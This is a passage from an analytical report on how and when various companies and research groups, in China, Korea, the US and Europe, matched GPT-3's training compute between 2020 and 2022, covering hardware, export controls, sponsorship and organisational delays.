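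Dividing the low estimate by six times the parameters gives about 44 billion tokens, less than a third of what the 82-billion-parameter model was trained on in its shorter run. Naver would have had little reason to stop training that early, although it may have announced the model before training had finished. Kim and colleagues left the 204-billion-parameter version out of their paper, which came out four months after the announcement. That would make sense if the model was still in training.

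Naver's hardware doesn't settle how much compute the model used. At the speed of the 82-billion-parameter run, 1,024 chips would have needed 10 days for the low estimate and about four months for the high one. Naver had the machine for about seven months before the announcement, so even the high estimate is possible. Training on 150 billion tokens would have used 1.8e23 FLOP, and training on 300 billion would have used 3.7e23. A figure in this range seems more likely than either the low or the high estimate. The model would have passed the threshold after 82 billion tokens.

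### PanGu-α and the Ascend 910

PanGu-α was the first of the four models to appear, in April 2021. Its developers came mainly from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, and Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen. They trained it on Huawei's Ascend 910 accelerators instead of Nvidia chips. Huawei launched the Ascend 910 in 2019 with a specified peak of 256 teraFLOP per second, about twice the V100's peak and four-fifths of the A100's.

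In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) report using 2,048 chips to train their largest model, which has 207 billion parameters. They also trained versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. They say they started the project because OpenAI offered only limited access to GPT-3 and because GPT-3 had learned mainly from English.

The parameters alone took up about 750 gigabytes, so Zeng and colleagues had to split the model over many chips, as the groups with GPUs did. They divided the 64 layers into 16 pipeline stages and split each stage over eight chips. One copy of the model therefore occupied 128 chips, and the cluster held 16 copies. As with Nvidia's GPUs, the chips that shared a layer were in the same server, and the pipeline ran between servers in the same rack.

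The software was Huawei's own MindSpore framework. An engineer writes the model as if for a single chip and adds notes on how to split each operation, and MindSpore works out what data the chips have to exchange. Huawei released this part of MindSpore publicly, so other groups with Ascend chips could use it.

Partway through the run, Zeng and colleagues cut the cluster from 2,048 chips to 1,024 because they wanted the rest for other experiments. The model's prediction error was still falling when training ended, and they describe the model as under-trained. They published standard test scores only for the 2.6-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions. For the largest version, they gave samples of its writing and its prediction error, which was lower than that of the smaller versions.

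PanGu-α's training compute depends on how many tokens it was trained on, and the evidence on that conflicts. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Yuan 1.0*, calculated PanGu-α's compute to compare it with their own model, and their result implies about 43 billion tokens. They presumably took that number from Zeng and colleagues' graph of PanGu-α's error against training tokens. By the 6ND rule, that many tokens would require 5.3e22 FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-3's compute.

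However, Zeng and colleagues also list a schedule of 260,000 training steps, half with 2,048 passages each and half with 1,024. At 1,024 tokens per passage, this would be 409 billion tokens and 5.1e23 FLOP, more than GPT-3 used. Their table of how often the model went through each part of the dataset also implies several hundred billion tokens. These numbers may describe a plan that the developers had not completed, since Kim and colleagues, writing five months later, referred to the 207-billion-parameter model as ongoing work. The figure of about 43 billion tokens is probably right for the model as published, because its developers called it under-trained and published no test scores for it.

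### When did PanGu-α train?

PanGu-α's main training run probably began at the end of December 2020 at the earliest. Nearly two-thirds of its dataset came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and Zeng and colleagues used pages collected from January 2018 to December 2020. They don't mention starting on an incomplete dataset. Cottier's date of about October 2020 is therefore probably too early. It would mean that a Chinese group was training a model of GPT-3's size only five months after OpenAI's paper.

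Preparing the data may not have delayed them much longer. Cleaning 20 terabytes of text took about 70 hours on their servers, and filtering it and removing duplicates took less than a day. They tested the model on a news article from 21 April 2021, so a usable version existed by then. The run therefore fell within the first four months of 2021, seven to eleven months after GPT-3's publication.

### ERNIE 3.0 Titan

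Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, also used Ascend chips. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* that they trained the 260-billion-parameter model on Ascend clusters at Peng Cheng Laboratory and on V100s in Baidu's own data centres. Baidu thus relied on the laboratory for part of its computing even though it had its own GPUs. Four Peng Cheng staff were among the paper's authors.

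Using two kinds of chip made the work harder because each has its own software. Ascend chips were fast at the large, regular calculations that make up most of a language model, but slow to start small ones and poor at handling inputs of varying size. ERNIE 3.0 Titan has some small layers besides its main network, and these took disproportionately long on the Ascend chips. A pipeline runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so dividing the model in a way that suited GPUs left many Ascend chips idle.

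Sun and colleagues at Baidu changed how they divided the model to suit the chips. With the default settings, one copy occupied 392 Ascend chips. Spreading it over 480, or 22% more, made training 2.19 times as fast, so each chip did almost 80% more useful work. The gain was nearly the same with four copies, which took 1,568 chips before the change and 1,920 after. The team also wrote code to keep the inputs a fixed size, and bypassed one layer of Huawei's software to work directly with a lower one.

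They also had to deal with hardware failures. Connections inside a server sometimes slowed suddenly, and GPUs developed memory errors. Baidu added a feature to its software that automatically replaced faulty machines and resumed training from a saved copy.

Memory also limited the shape of the model. Sun and colleagues found that wider layers would have made the model's output table difficult to fit into a server with eight 32-gigabyte chips. They therefore kept the main width at 12,288, the same as GPT-3's, and added parameters elsewhere in each layer.

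How much compute the model used is unknown because Sun and colleagues don't give the number of training tokens, the length of the run or the number of V100s. They say the model was still in training when they published their results in December 2021. It would have needed to train on 64 billion tokens to reach the 1e23 threshold and about 200 billion to match GPT-3's compute.

Even with enough tokens, ERNIE 3.0 Titan would only partly fit Cottier's definition, which describes a text predictor. Baidu's model learned to predict the next token, but it also learned to fill in missing words, put shuffled sentences back in order and identify relations between things listed in a database of facts.

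### Yuan 1.0

Of the three Chinese models, Yuan 1.0 comes closest to GPT-3's compute, at least on published figures. Inspur, a Chinese server maker, developed it. Wu and colleagues trained its 245.7 billion parameters on 180 billion tokens with 2,128 GPUs. They don't name the type of GPU or the owner of the cluster.

Counted in the same way as GPT-3, Yuan used about 3,070 petaflop/s-days of training compute, or 2.65e23 FLOP. This is 84% of GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days and well above the threshold. The Yuan paper lists a higher figure for Yuan, 4,095, next to GPT-3's 3,640. It calculated Yuan's figure with 8 operations per parameter per token, which includes recomputed work, but took GPT-3's from OpenAI, which used 6.

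Wu and colleagues report a stable speed of 45% of the GPUs' peak. If that figure includes recomputed work, an uninterrupted run would have taken about 14 days on A100s or 34 days on V100s. A company that had the cluster could feasibly have done either.

To get this speed, Wu and colleagues chose the shape of the model to suit the hardware. A model can have the same number of parameters with many narrow layers or fewer wide ones. Wide layers give each chip more arithmetic to do for every piece of data it exchanges, and fewer layers allow a shorter pipeline. Yuan has 76 layers of width 16,384, while GPT-3 has 96 layers of width 12,288. They also used large batches of 3,360 passages, divided among seven copies of the model. Each copy processed its 480 passages through a 38-stage pipeline, so idle time was (38 − 1)/480, or about 8%, of the ideal computing time, compared with 14% to 21% for Megatron-Turing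 NLG.

Wu and colleagues call the cost of computing the bottleneck for researchers who want to build models of this size. As evidence, they cite the unconfirmed figure of 10,000 GPUs for GPT-3's training run. Their own cluster had about a fifth as many.

Yuan's ability is hard to compare with that of the other models. Wu and colleagues report a lower training error for Yuan than for GPT-3, 1.64 against 1.73, but the two models learned from text in different languages, so the errors can't be compared. They also show Yuan far ahead of PanGu-α on two Chinese question-answering tests, but the PanGu-α scores they use match those Zeng and colleagues published for the 13-billion-parameter version, which is about a twentieth of Yuan's size.

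### What did the United States restrict?

American restrictions in 2020 and 2021 affected Huawei's ability to make chips much more than they affected other Chinese companies' ability to buy them.

In May 2019, the US Commerce Department placed Huawei on its Entity List, so American companies needed a licence to sell to it. Huawei could still design its own chips and have the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produce them, as it did with the Ascend 910. On 15 May 2020, two weeks before OpenAI published GPT-3, the department extended its rules to foreign manufacturers that used American equipment or software to make chips to Huawei's designs. Practically every advanced factory used such equipment or software. Manufacturers had 120 days to deliver chips already in production, and TSMC announced in July that it did not plan to supply Huawei after 14 September 2020. In August, the department extended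 the rule to chips designed by other companies, so that Huawei could not get around it by buying those instead.

Huawei had no good replacement for TSMC. SMIC, the leading Chinese chip manufacturer, could not yet mass-produce chips as advanced as the Ascend 910, and the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020.

Other Chinese companies, including Baidu and Inspur, could still legally buy Nvidia's best chips in 2021. The A100 came out in May 2020, and the United States did not require a licence for sales to China in general until August 2022. Before then, it restricted sales only to particular buyers, such as Huawei and, from April 2021, several Chinese supercomputing centres. South Korea faced no such restrictions, so Naver could order a complete Nvidia machine.

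All four models therefore appeared before the general restrictions on AI chips. The earlier rule against Huawei's manufacturers could have affected PanGu-α and ERNIE 3.0 Titan, because both groups trained their models after TSMC had stopped deliveries. Their chips were almost certainly made before then. A shortage of new chips may have made it harder for Zeng and colleagues to keep all 2,048 chips for one model, but they mention only competing experiments, which are common on any shared cluster.

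### How far did the Ascend chips get?

The two Ascend projects show that a group could run one training job on about 2,000 accelerators without Nvidia's chips or software. Zeng and colleagues did this within a year of GPT-3's publication, and Baidu's engineers later adapted a different model and software framework to the same hardware.

The cluster was also large enough to match GPT-3. At their specified peak, 2,048 Ascend 910s can perform 524 petaFLOP per second, 1.6 times as much as Naver's 1,024 A100s. At the 20% utilisation that Naver's reported figures imply, they would have completed GPT-3's 3.15e23 FLOP in 35 days, and half as many chips would have taken 70 days. The full cluster would have needed only six days at that utilisation for the 5.3e22 FLOP that PanGu-α probably used. Its developers therefore either used their chips much less efficiently than Naver did or had them for only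 a short time. They published neither the speed nor the length of the run, so it is hard to tell which. ERNIE 3.0 Titan reports that a better division of the model nearly doubled the work each Ascend chip did, so inefficiency could have been a large part of the explanation.

PanGu-α is therefore weak evidence that chips alone were enough. Its developers had more raw computing power than Naver but still seem to have used only a sixth of GPT-3's compute. ERNIE 3.0 Titan may have used more on Peng Cheng's chips, but this cannot be confirmed without a token count. Other Chinese companies could not count on getting compute this way, because they would have needed access to existing Ascend chips, and Huawei could not readily make more after September 2020.

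## How did groups without their own supercomputer fare?

Some groups that wanted a model like GPT-3 had no supercomputer and no parent company that owned one. They had people who could train large models but had to find the hardware elsewhere, so they are the closest thing to a test of whether a lack of chips or a lack of knowledge held rivals back. The table lists the four main cases, and its last column is based on Cottier's survey.

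| Model | Developer | Parameters | Finished | Source of the chips | At least 1e23 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | About June 2021 | Probably rented | Yes |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 20 billion | January 2022 | Lent by CoreWeave, a cloud company | No |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 176 billion | July 2022 | French state supercomputer | Yes |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University | 130 billion | By August 2022 | Sponsored by Zhipu.AI, a startup | Yes |

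### EleutherAI's first models

EleutherAI is a research group that anyone can join through a public chat server. It formed in July 2020, two months after OpenAI published GPT-3, to make a version that anyone could use and study. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe the early members, who worked without pay, as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields.

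EleutherAI's first chips were TPUs that Google lent to researchers for free through its TensorFlow Research Cloud. In 2021 the group released models with 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, then GPT-J, which had 6 billion, about a thirtieth as many as GPT-3. Toby Shevlane, a researcher who interviewed EleutherAI's co-founder Connor Leahy, wrote that compute was the group's greatest bottleneck and that Google's scheme did not provide enough of it.

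Data was less of a problem. EleutherAI's members assembled the Pile, 825 GiB of text from 22 sources, and put it online. Nvidia and Microsoft took much of the training text for Megatron-Turing NLG from it. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports that AI21 Labs privately confirmed training Jurassic-1 on the Pile. Companies with more chips could therefore train models of GPT-3's size on EleutherAI's dataset, while EleutherAI could not.

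### GPT-NeoX-20B

For its next model, EleutherAI used GPUs from CoreWeave, which was then setting up its cloud business. The cluster had 12 servers with eight A100s each, or 96 chips. Their combined peak speed was 30 petaFLOP per second, less than a tenth that of Naver's 1,024 A100s.

Black and colleagues divided the model so that each copy fitted on one server. They split each layer over two chips and arranged the layers in a pipeline of four stages, so each copy used eight chips. There were 12 copies in all. Data had to pass between servers only to average the corrections from different copies. Each copy processed its share of a batch in 32 pieces, so idle time was (4 − 1)/32, or about 9%, of the ideal computing time.

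Each chip ran at 117 teraFLOP per second, or 37.5% of its peak. That speed probably includes recomputing intermediate results that the software had discarded. If so, utilisation was about 28% counting only the 6ND operations, roughly the same as Nvidia and Microsoft achieved on Selene and DeepMind with Gopher. EleutherAI's volunteers had an easier task, though, since a model that fits on one server needs much less communication and 96 chips break down less often than several thousand.

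The model trained for 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or 472 billion tokens in total. By the 6ND rule, that takes 5.7e22 FLOP, which is 18% of GPT-3's compute and about as much as PanGu-α probably used. Cottier gives a higher figure of 9.3e22 FLOP, or 30% of GPT-3's compute. (He writes "roughly 3x" GPT-3's compute at one point, evidently a slip for a third.) Counting recomputed work raises the first figure to 7.6e22, which explains only part of the difference. All three figures are below the 1e23 threshold.

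Training took about 78 days at the reported speed, if that speed includes recomputed work. The same 96 chips would have needed about 14 months to perform GPT-3's 3.15e23 FLOP. Memory would also have been a problem. At the 20 bytes per parameter that Nvidia and Microsoft used, one copy of a 175-billion-parameter model would have taken up 3.5 of the cluster's 3.84 terabytes, leaving very little room for intermediate results.

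Besides limiting the model's size, the shortage kept Black and colleagues from trying different training settings at full scale, so they took the batch size from GPT-3 and chose a learning rate between those OpenAI had published for its models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They think these settings were almost certainly not the best. They also lacked the resources to test at scale whether removing duplicate text from the Pile would help. They found a coding mistake in the model's layers too late to restart the run, but later tests on small models suggested that it did no harm.

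### Was EleutherAI short of chips or of skill?

Sid Black, the model's lead developer, told Cottier that the team lacked compute more than talent. He first said they probably could have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more GPUs. After reading a draft in which Cottier doubted this, Black estimated a 40 to 50% chance that the team had the necessary skill.

In one place, Cottier is 65% confident that EleutherAI could have replicated GPT-3 by February 2022 with enough compute. In another, he calls Black, who was judging his own team, overconfident. There he says only that success seems more than 20% likely, because a team that has never tried a run of this size will meet problems it didn't foresee. The two estimates measure slightly different things, since a team that could succeed might still fail, but together they leave a wide range.

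The team's utilisation and its earlier models support Black's view. Stella Biderman, the project's lead scientist, told Cottier that the team was not starting from scratch, since it had already trained several models with between 1 billion and 6 billion parameters. The team also spent a lot of time getting advice from researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. But Biderman added that it had too little compute to do enough testing and "probably got a bit lucky". The final run used about two-thirds of the project's compute, whereas Cottier assumes a third for a typical project. An untested run of GPT-3's size would have been much riskier.

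EleutherAI also had problems that more chips would not have solved. Phang and colleagues report that volunteers often lost interest in a project or delivered work late or not at all. For GPT-NeoX-20B, this left most of the work to Black and Biderman, with Black contributing more than twice as much. A run on a thousand GPUs needs people to watch for failures for weeks, which is a lot to ask of volunteers.

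Better knowledge could have made up for some of the missing hardware. According to DeepMind's scaling laws of March 2022, a much smaller model could match GPT-3's prediction error with a third of the compute if it trained on four times as much text as GPT-3 did. EleutherAI's 96 chips could have trained such a model in less than five months. But DeepMind published these laws two months after GPT-NeoX-20B finished training. EleutherAI would also have needed much more text, since its run had already gone through the whole Pile and started a second pass. Cottier thought the group was capable of replicating GPT-3 by December 2022 if it could collect the data, which he considered a much smaller obstacle than compute or engineering had been.

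### Jurassic-1

AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup, announced Jurassic-1 in August 2021. Cottier estimates that the company finished training the largest version, Jumbo, in about June, with a 90% interval from April to August. By that estimate, AI21 had a model of GPT-3's size about seven months before EleutherAI finished a 20-billion-parameter model. AI21 sold access to Jurassic-1 over the internet, as OpenAI did with GPT-3.

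AI21 Labs had reportedly raised $34.5 million by then, far less than Google or Naver had, but enough to rent the chips. If Jumbo trained on as many tokens as GPT-3, it needed 6 × 178 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or 3.2e23 FLOP. An A100 at 30% utilisation performs 3.4e17 FLOP in an hour, so the run would have taken about 950,000 chip-hours.

Cottier's cost model shows how much more a developer would pay to rent chips than to own them. It multiplies the rental price by a factor that depends on how the developer gets its chips. The factor is 1 for a customer who makes no commitment and 0.63 for one who signs up with Google for a year. Cottier assumes 0.3 for a developer that owns its chips. The table applies these factors to Jumbo at Google's 2022 price of $2.93 per A100-hour. The whole-project figures use his assumption that total compute costs three times as much as the final run.

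| How the developer gets its chips | Final run | Whole project | Whole project as a share of $34.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents without a commitment | $2.8 million | $8.4 million | 24% |
| Rents for a year | $1.8 million | $5.3 million | 15% |
| Owns them | $0.8 million | $2.5 million | 7% |

By this estimate, renting chips costs two to three times as much as owning them. Renting would have used up a large part of AI21's money, but it would not have stopped the company from training its model. Cottier calls the model a huge investment for AI21 and takes it as evidence of how much some developers were willing to pay. The discount for owned chips is the weakest part of the calculation, because he applies the same one to every owner.

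Jurassic-1 shows that a developer did not need its own supercomputer, or a parent company with one, to match GPT-3. It doesn't show that money was enough, since AI21 also had researchers who specialised in language models. Both AI21 and EleutherAI built on Nvidia's public Megatron-LM software. The clearest difference between them was that AI21 could pay for compute, while EleutherAI had to use what others gave it.

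### BLOOM and GLM-130B

BigScience, the group that made BLOOM, was a temporary collaboration of academic, industrial and independent researchers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had raised at least $40 million, started it with French public research bodies. Two of these, CNRS and GENCI, gave the project about €3 million worth of computing on Jean Zay, a supercomputer owned by the French state. BigScience finished BLOOM in July 2022, 26 months after GPT-3's publication, and Cottier rates the two models as similarly capable.

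Cottier values the grant at about $3.4 million. At Google's rental price, that would buy 1.16 million A100-hours, enough for GPT-3's 3.15e23 FLOP at 24% utilisation. A competent team could therefore match GPT-3 on a grant of this size, but only if it wasted little on tests and failed runs. By the same measure, CoreWeave's contribution to GPT-NeoX-20B was worth about $800,000, including the preliminary work.

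BigScience also had more people to draw on than EleutherAI. Cottier thinks it succeeded by attracting many contributors and letting the best ones take on the central work. Stas Bekman, a paid employee of Hugging Face, seems to have contributed the most to the model's development. The group had gained experience from an earlier model, and by 2022 it could use public software and published methods that did not exist in 2020. BLOOM's success therefore came from donated compute, a company's engineers and two years of other groups' work.

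GLM-130B is the clearest case of a university matching GPT-3 with sponsored compute. A group at Tsinghua University in Beijing developed the Chinese-English model and announced it in August 2022. The startup Zhipu.AI sponsored all the training compute. The project's leader also had a position at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-supported laboratory.

GLM-130B's developers reported that it beat GPT-3 by about one percentage point on a test of academic knowledge, four points on predicting the last word of a passage and nine on a collection of varied tasks. Developers tend to publish comparisons that favour their own model, but Cottier, who spent only about two hours examining GLM-130B, still thinks it was probably better than GPT-3 overall.

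### What did the sponsors gain?

EleutherAI lacked chips, but it had knowledge that CoreWeave needed. CoreWeave planned to buy Nvidia GPUs and rent them to companies that train large models, but it had no machine-learning engineers to tell it what those customers would need. As Leahy described the arrangement to Shevlane, EleutherAI tested the hardware and worked out what the training required, CoreWeave bought equipment accordingly, and EleutherAI could train its model and release it for free.

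Google had a similar reason to lend TPUs. Graduate students at Brown University had used its scheme to replicate GPT-2, and one of them told Shevlane that Google wanted to test its systems and see more published research that relied on TPUs. Companies had to pay to use the chips for their own products.

Sponsorship lets a government take part in AI development without hiring a team. France contributed mainly computing time on a machine it already had, and got a large language model that anyone could download. Peng Cheng Laboratory supported Baidu in a similar way. Cottier found no state laboratory that had trained a GPT-3-like model entirely by itself, which he attributes partly to the higher salaries, greater prestige and lighter bureaucracy at companies.

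A sponsored group can only use as much compute as its sponsor can spare. CoreWeave could not give EleutherAI enough GPUs to replicate GPT-3 because its budget was limited and chips were in short supply. Cottier concludes that by late 2022, sponsorship in the West had only helped smaller groups catch up to where the leading labs had been in 2020.

### Did anyone match GPT-3 without a company?

Cottier found no academic group, independent group, very small company or state laboratory that had produced a GPT-3-like model on its own by September 2022. He is 85% confident that every publicly known model of this kind came from a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million, or from a collaboration that included such a company. Even BLOOM depended on a company, Hugging Face, for engineers, and GLM-130B depended on another, Zhipu.AI, for money.

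The hardware gap was large. EleutherAI trained its biggest model on 96 A100s, while Nvidia and Microsoft used an estimated 2,240 to 3,360 of the same type, or 23 to 35 times as many. DeepMind's 4,096 TPUs had about 17 times the peak speed of EleutherAI's cluster. The Brown students had replicated GPT-2, but GPT-3 needed roughly a hundred times as much compute.

A researcher who trained large language models at an AI safety lab told Cottier that the main bottleneck in academia was hiring engineers to write the software. Doctoral students don't usually learn how to split a model over many machines, and universities give them little reward for it. So more chips alone might not have been enough for a typical academic group, although they probably would have brought EleutherAI much closer to matching GPT-3.

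Cottier's survey covers only models that someone announced. It leaves out groups that worked out the cost of a training run and never started, so it could make compute look like less of a barrier than it was. It would also miss any model an intelligence agency had trained in secret. Cottier considers such projects plausible but knows of none.

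## Why did some companies with enough chips come late?

Google had enough chips to train a model of GPT-3's size about a year before OpenAI published one. Yet it did not clearly surpass GPT-3 until it built PaLM, a dense model with 540 billion parameters. Cottier estimates that Google finished training PaLM in about November 2021, 18 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Google announced PaLM in April 2022. Its sister company DeepMind had finished Gopher 11 months before PaLM. Google's delay is the strongest evidence that chips alone did not decide which labs matched GPT-3.

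### What did Google train instead?

Google ran large training jobs for other kinds of model before GPT-3 appeared. One of them trained Meena, a chatbot from January 2020. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) puts the electricity for training Meena at 232 megawatt-hours and the average draw at 289 watts per chip. That is about 800,000 chip-hours, or slightly fewer if the 232 megawatt-hours include power for the building. DeepMind's TPUv3s drew almost the same power, and 800,000 TPUv3 hours at 30% utilisation would amount to about 1.1e23 FLOP, the figure Cottier gives for Meena.

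Google used about a third as much compute as GPT-3 to train Meena, a model with only about 2.7 billion parameters. Thoppilan and colleagues report that Meena's training text was 40 billion words long, so by the 6ND rule the model must have gone through that text roughly a hundred times. The same compute could have trained a model with 60 billion parameters on as many tokens as GPT-3 was trained on.

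Google also built models with more parameters than GPT-3, but these were sparse and took little energy to train. Training GShard-600B, a translation model with 600 billion parameters, used 24 megawatt-hours, about a tenth as much as Meena.

The next large dense model was LaMDA. A Google paper from September 2021 used LaMDA's base model, so Google had trained a model with roughly GPT-3's compute by then. Cottier thinks this base model was probably weaker than GPT-3 overall. This may be partly because Google designed it for conversation and included 1.1 billion dialogues in its training data. Google's delay was at most 15 months if matching GPT-3 means using as much compute, and about 18 months if it means building a clearly better model.

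| Google model | Date | Parameters | Training compute | Multiple of GPT-3's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | January 2020 | About 2.7 billion | 1.1e23 FLOP | 0.35 |
| LaMDA | By September 2021 | 137 billion | 2.7e23 to 3.55e23 FLOP | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| PaLM | About November 2021 | 540 billion | 2.5e24 FLOP | 8 |

Google trained PaLM on two pods of TPUv4s, the generation after the chips it used for LaMDA. The run took 2.5e24 FLOP, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Its utilisation was 46%, not counting recomputed work.

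Google may have waited for the new chips because it wanted a model much larger than GPT-3. PaLM would have taken about six months to train at the speed DeepMind got from four TPUv3 pods with Gopher. But this doesn't explain why Google didn't train a model like GPT-3 in 2020, when it could have done so on a single TPUv3 pod in less than four months.

### Who decided how Google used its chips?

Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research who worked on a project close to LaMDA, told Cottier that Google and similar labs could have afforded to build their own version of GPT-3 earlier than OpenAI did, but she wasn't sure whether it would have been a priority. Cottier attributes most of the delay to a belief at Google that scaling up language models was relatively uninteresting. Turc's comment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it.

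David Luan, who led engineering at OpenAI and later spent a year in charge of Google's work on large language models, gave a more specific explanation in a March 2024 Latent Space interview, *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. He recalled worrying every day during the work on GPT-3 that Google would get there first. Google had the compute and employed the people who had invented the underlying technology. One of them, Noam Shazeer, had already given a talk about wanting a trillion-parameter model.

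Luan blames a system called the Brain Credit Marketplace for Google's delay. Researchers at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, each received credits to buy chips at prices set by supply and demand. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues not to do their own work. Luan thinks Google would have beaten OpenAI easily if it had given Shazeer half its TPUs.

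If Luan is right, Google's language-model researchers lacked access to compute even though the company had plenty of chips. But Google could have fixed this by changing an internal rule. DeepMind used 4,096 of Google's chips for Gopher in late 2020, so the company could evidently spare that many for one language model. Shazeer's case also suggests that the people who allocated the chips had to believe in scaling, not just the researchers.

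Luan spoke roughly four years after the events and was explaining his former team's success. He saw Google's system from the inside only after leaving OpenAI, in the year or so before he founded a startup in January 2022. The credit market may have worked differently in early 2020, when Google would have had to start in order to compete with GPT-3.

### Why was DeepMind faster?

DeepMind had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that the work started soon after he arrived. It was meant to support research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Irving said that GPT-3 then added "an organizational push". Rae and colleagues also say that OpenAI's work helped inspire Gopher.

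According to Irving, DeepMind had a head start of several months over labs that took up the idea only after reading OpenAI's paper. It also had a reason other than sales to want large language models. Cottier considers the seven months DeepMind took to catch up unusually fast and doubts that this generalises to other labs.

DeepMind was also accustomed to using large amounts of compute on a single project. Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* cites an OpenAI estimate of 1,860 petaflop/s-days for AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. That is about half of GPT-3's 3,640.

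Branwen expected DeepMind to be slow. In an essay, Branwen argued that Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people to match GPT-3 but did not believe that simply making models larger would lead to general intelligence. Branwen thought that Google Brain was too focused on practical uses and that DeepMind preferred to look for the right algorithms piece by piece, using the brain as its guide. In late October 2020, Branwen noted that no lab had published a dense model even a tenth as large as GPT-3.

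DeepMind started training Gopher the following month and did not publish the results for a year. Branwen was wrong about DeepMind, at least by late 2020, though the judgement about Google Brain fits Luan's account better. Observers could see only what labs published, so a lack of announcements was poor evidence of what a lab believed or was working on.

### Meta, Amazon and Apple

Meta, the owner of Facebook, finished OPT-175B, its replication of GPT-3, in January 2022, 20 months after OpenAI's paper. Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days, including 33 days of training. By that estimate, Meta started the project in October or November 2021, so about 17 of the 20 months passed before it began.

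Cost probably didn't hold Meta back, since Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $1.7 million, a small sum for a company of Meta's size. A lack of tools could explain some of the delay, because Meta built on Nvidia's Megatron-LM software, and Narayanan and colleagues did not publish their method for scaling it to thousands of GPUs until April 2021. But that still leaves about six months unexplained. Branwen described Facebook's AI lab in 2020 as uninterested in scaling, though this was only an outsider's impression. Cottier gives no account from inside Meta of why it started when it did, so the delay could reflect doubts about scaling, other uses for its chips or something else.

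There is even less evidence on Amazon and Apple. In 2022, Amazon published AlexaTM 20B, a model with 20 billion parameters. Cottier mentions that it beat GPT-3 on two sets of language tests, but he did not examine its performance more widely. He describes no comparable model from Apple. Neither fact shows whether these companies lacked chips in 2020, lacked interest or had unpublished projects.

### How much earlier than expected was GPT-3?

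If most labs doubted that a model of GPT-3's size was worth the money, GPT-3 should have come as a surprise. Cottier used three methods to work out when experts would have expected it, and combining them, he estimates that it appeared 11 months early, with a 90% interval from 5 to 17 months.

| Method | Expected date | Months after GPT-3's publication | Weight | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
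| Average trend in training compute | June 2022 | 25 | 30% | 7.5 months |
| Date when the trend reaches a tenth of GPT-3's compute | July 2020 | 2 | 50% | 1.0 month |
| One researcher's remark | May 2021 | 12 | 20% | 2.4 months |

Cottier took the average trend from the research group Epoch's chart of notable AI models and read off when a typical model would use as much compute as GPT-3. He acknowledges that this date is probably too late, because experts would not have expected the largest model of its time to follow the average.

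To correct for this, Cottier looked at how far the models trained with the most compute usually exceeded the trend. Models with ten times the typical compute were common, and Meena was one of them. So he also estimated when the trend would reach 3e22 FLOP, a tenth of GPT-3's compute. GPT-3 came only two months before that date. He trusts this result more, although he judged the usual gap by eye.

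The remaining input to Cottier's estimate is a comment by a researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety lab. The researcher thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other labs to scale about a year earlier than they otherwise would have, but said it was hard to know for sure. Cottier calls the comment offhand. It is also about GPT-3's effect on other labs, whereas Cottier was trying to estimate when experts expected such a model to appear.

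The average depends heavily on the method that Cottier considers biased, which supplies 7.5 of the 11 months. Without it, the other two methods would average about five months. His 90% interval also looks too narrow. It excludes the results of two of his three methods (2 months and 25 months), and he concedes that it should probably be wider because the methods are not independent. GPT-3 probably came somewhat early, but we can't tell from these inputs whether it was by a few months or more than a year.

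### Did GPT-3 speed up its rivals?

Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up work on scaling language models by six months at both DeepMind and Google, with a 90% interval from 1 to 18 months. If six months is right, DeepMind would have finished Gopher in about June 2021 had it not known about GPT-3. If the speedup was only one month, knowing about GPT-3 made almost no difference.

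Cottier's six-month estimate is a judgement, not a calculation. It is based on how surprising GPT-3 was and how much attention it got, so it has the same weaknesses as the 11-month estimate. Irving confirmed that GPT-3 influenced DeepMind but did not say by how many months. Turc's comment is about what Google could have done before GPT-3, not how its plans changed afterwards. Cottier applies the same six months to both companies, although DeepMind had already started scaling and Google seems to have been less interested.

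Cottier also could not tell what had influenced the two labs. They may have learned something from people who knew OpenAI's work before it was public, from the paper, or from the later publicity. Public interest grew mainly after users began posting examples of GPT-3's writing on Twitter, and he is very uncertain how much that interest affected decisions at the leading labs.

### Is belief in scaling an algorithmic insight?

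A company with the chips and engineers to train a model like GPT-3 might still not think it worth the money. That decision depends on what its managers expect from the model and what else they could do with the same chips. Cottier thinks that DeepMind's researchers may have understood the benefits of scaling about as well as OpenAI's, and that OpenAI was more willing to bet on it.

Before GPT-3, the benefits of training a much larger model were uncertain. Kaplan and colleagues had found that prediction error fell smoothly as models grew, but the trend could have stopped at larger sizes, and it did not show what a model with lower error would be able to do. Even Branwen, who strongly advocated scaling after GPT-3, had suspected from earlier models that the returns were beginning to shrink and that going beyond 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. Brown and colleagues then showed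 with GPT-3 that the trend continued to 175 billion parameters and that a model of that size could do new tasks after seeing a few examples.

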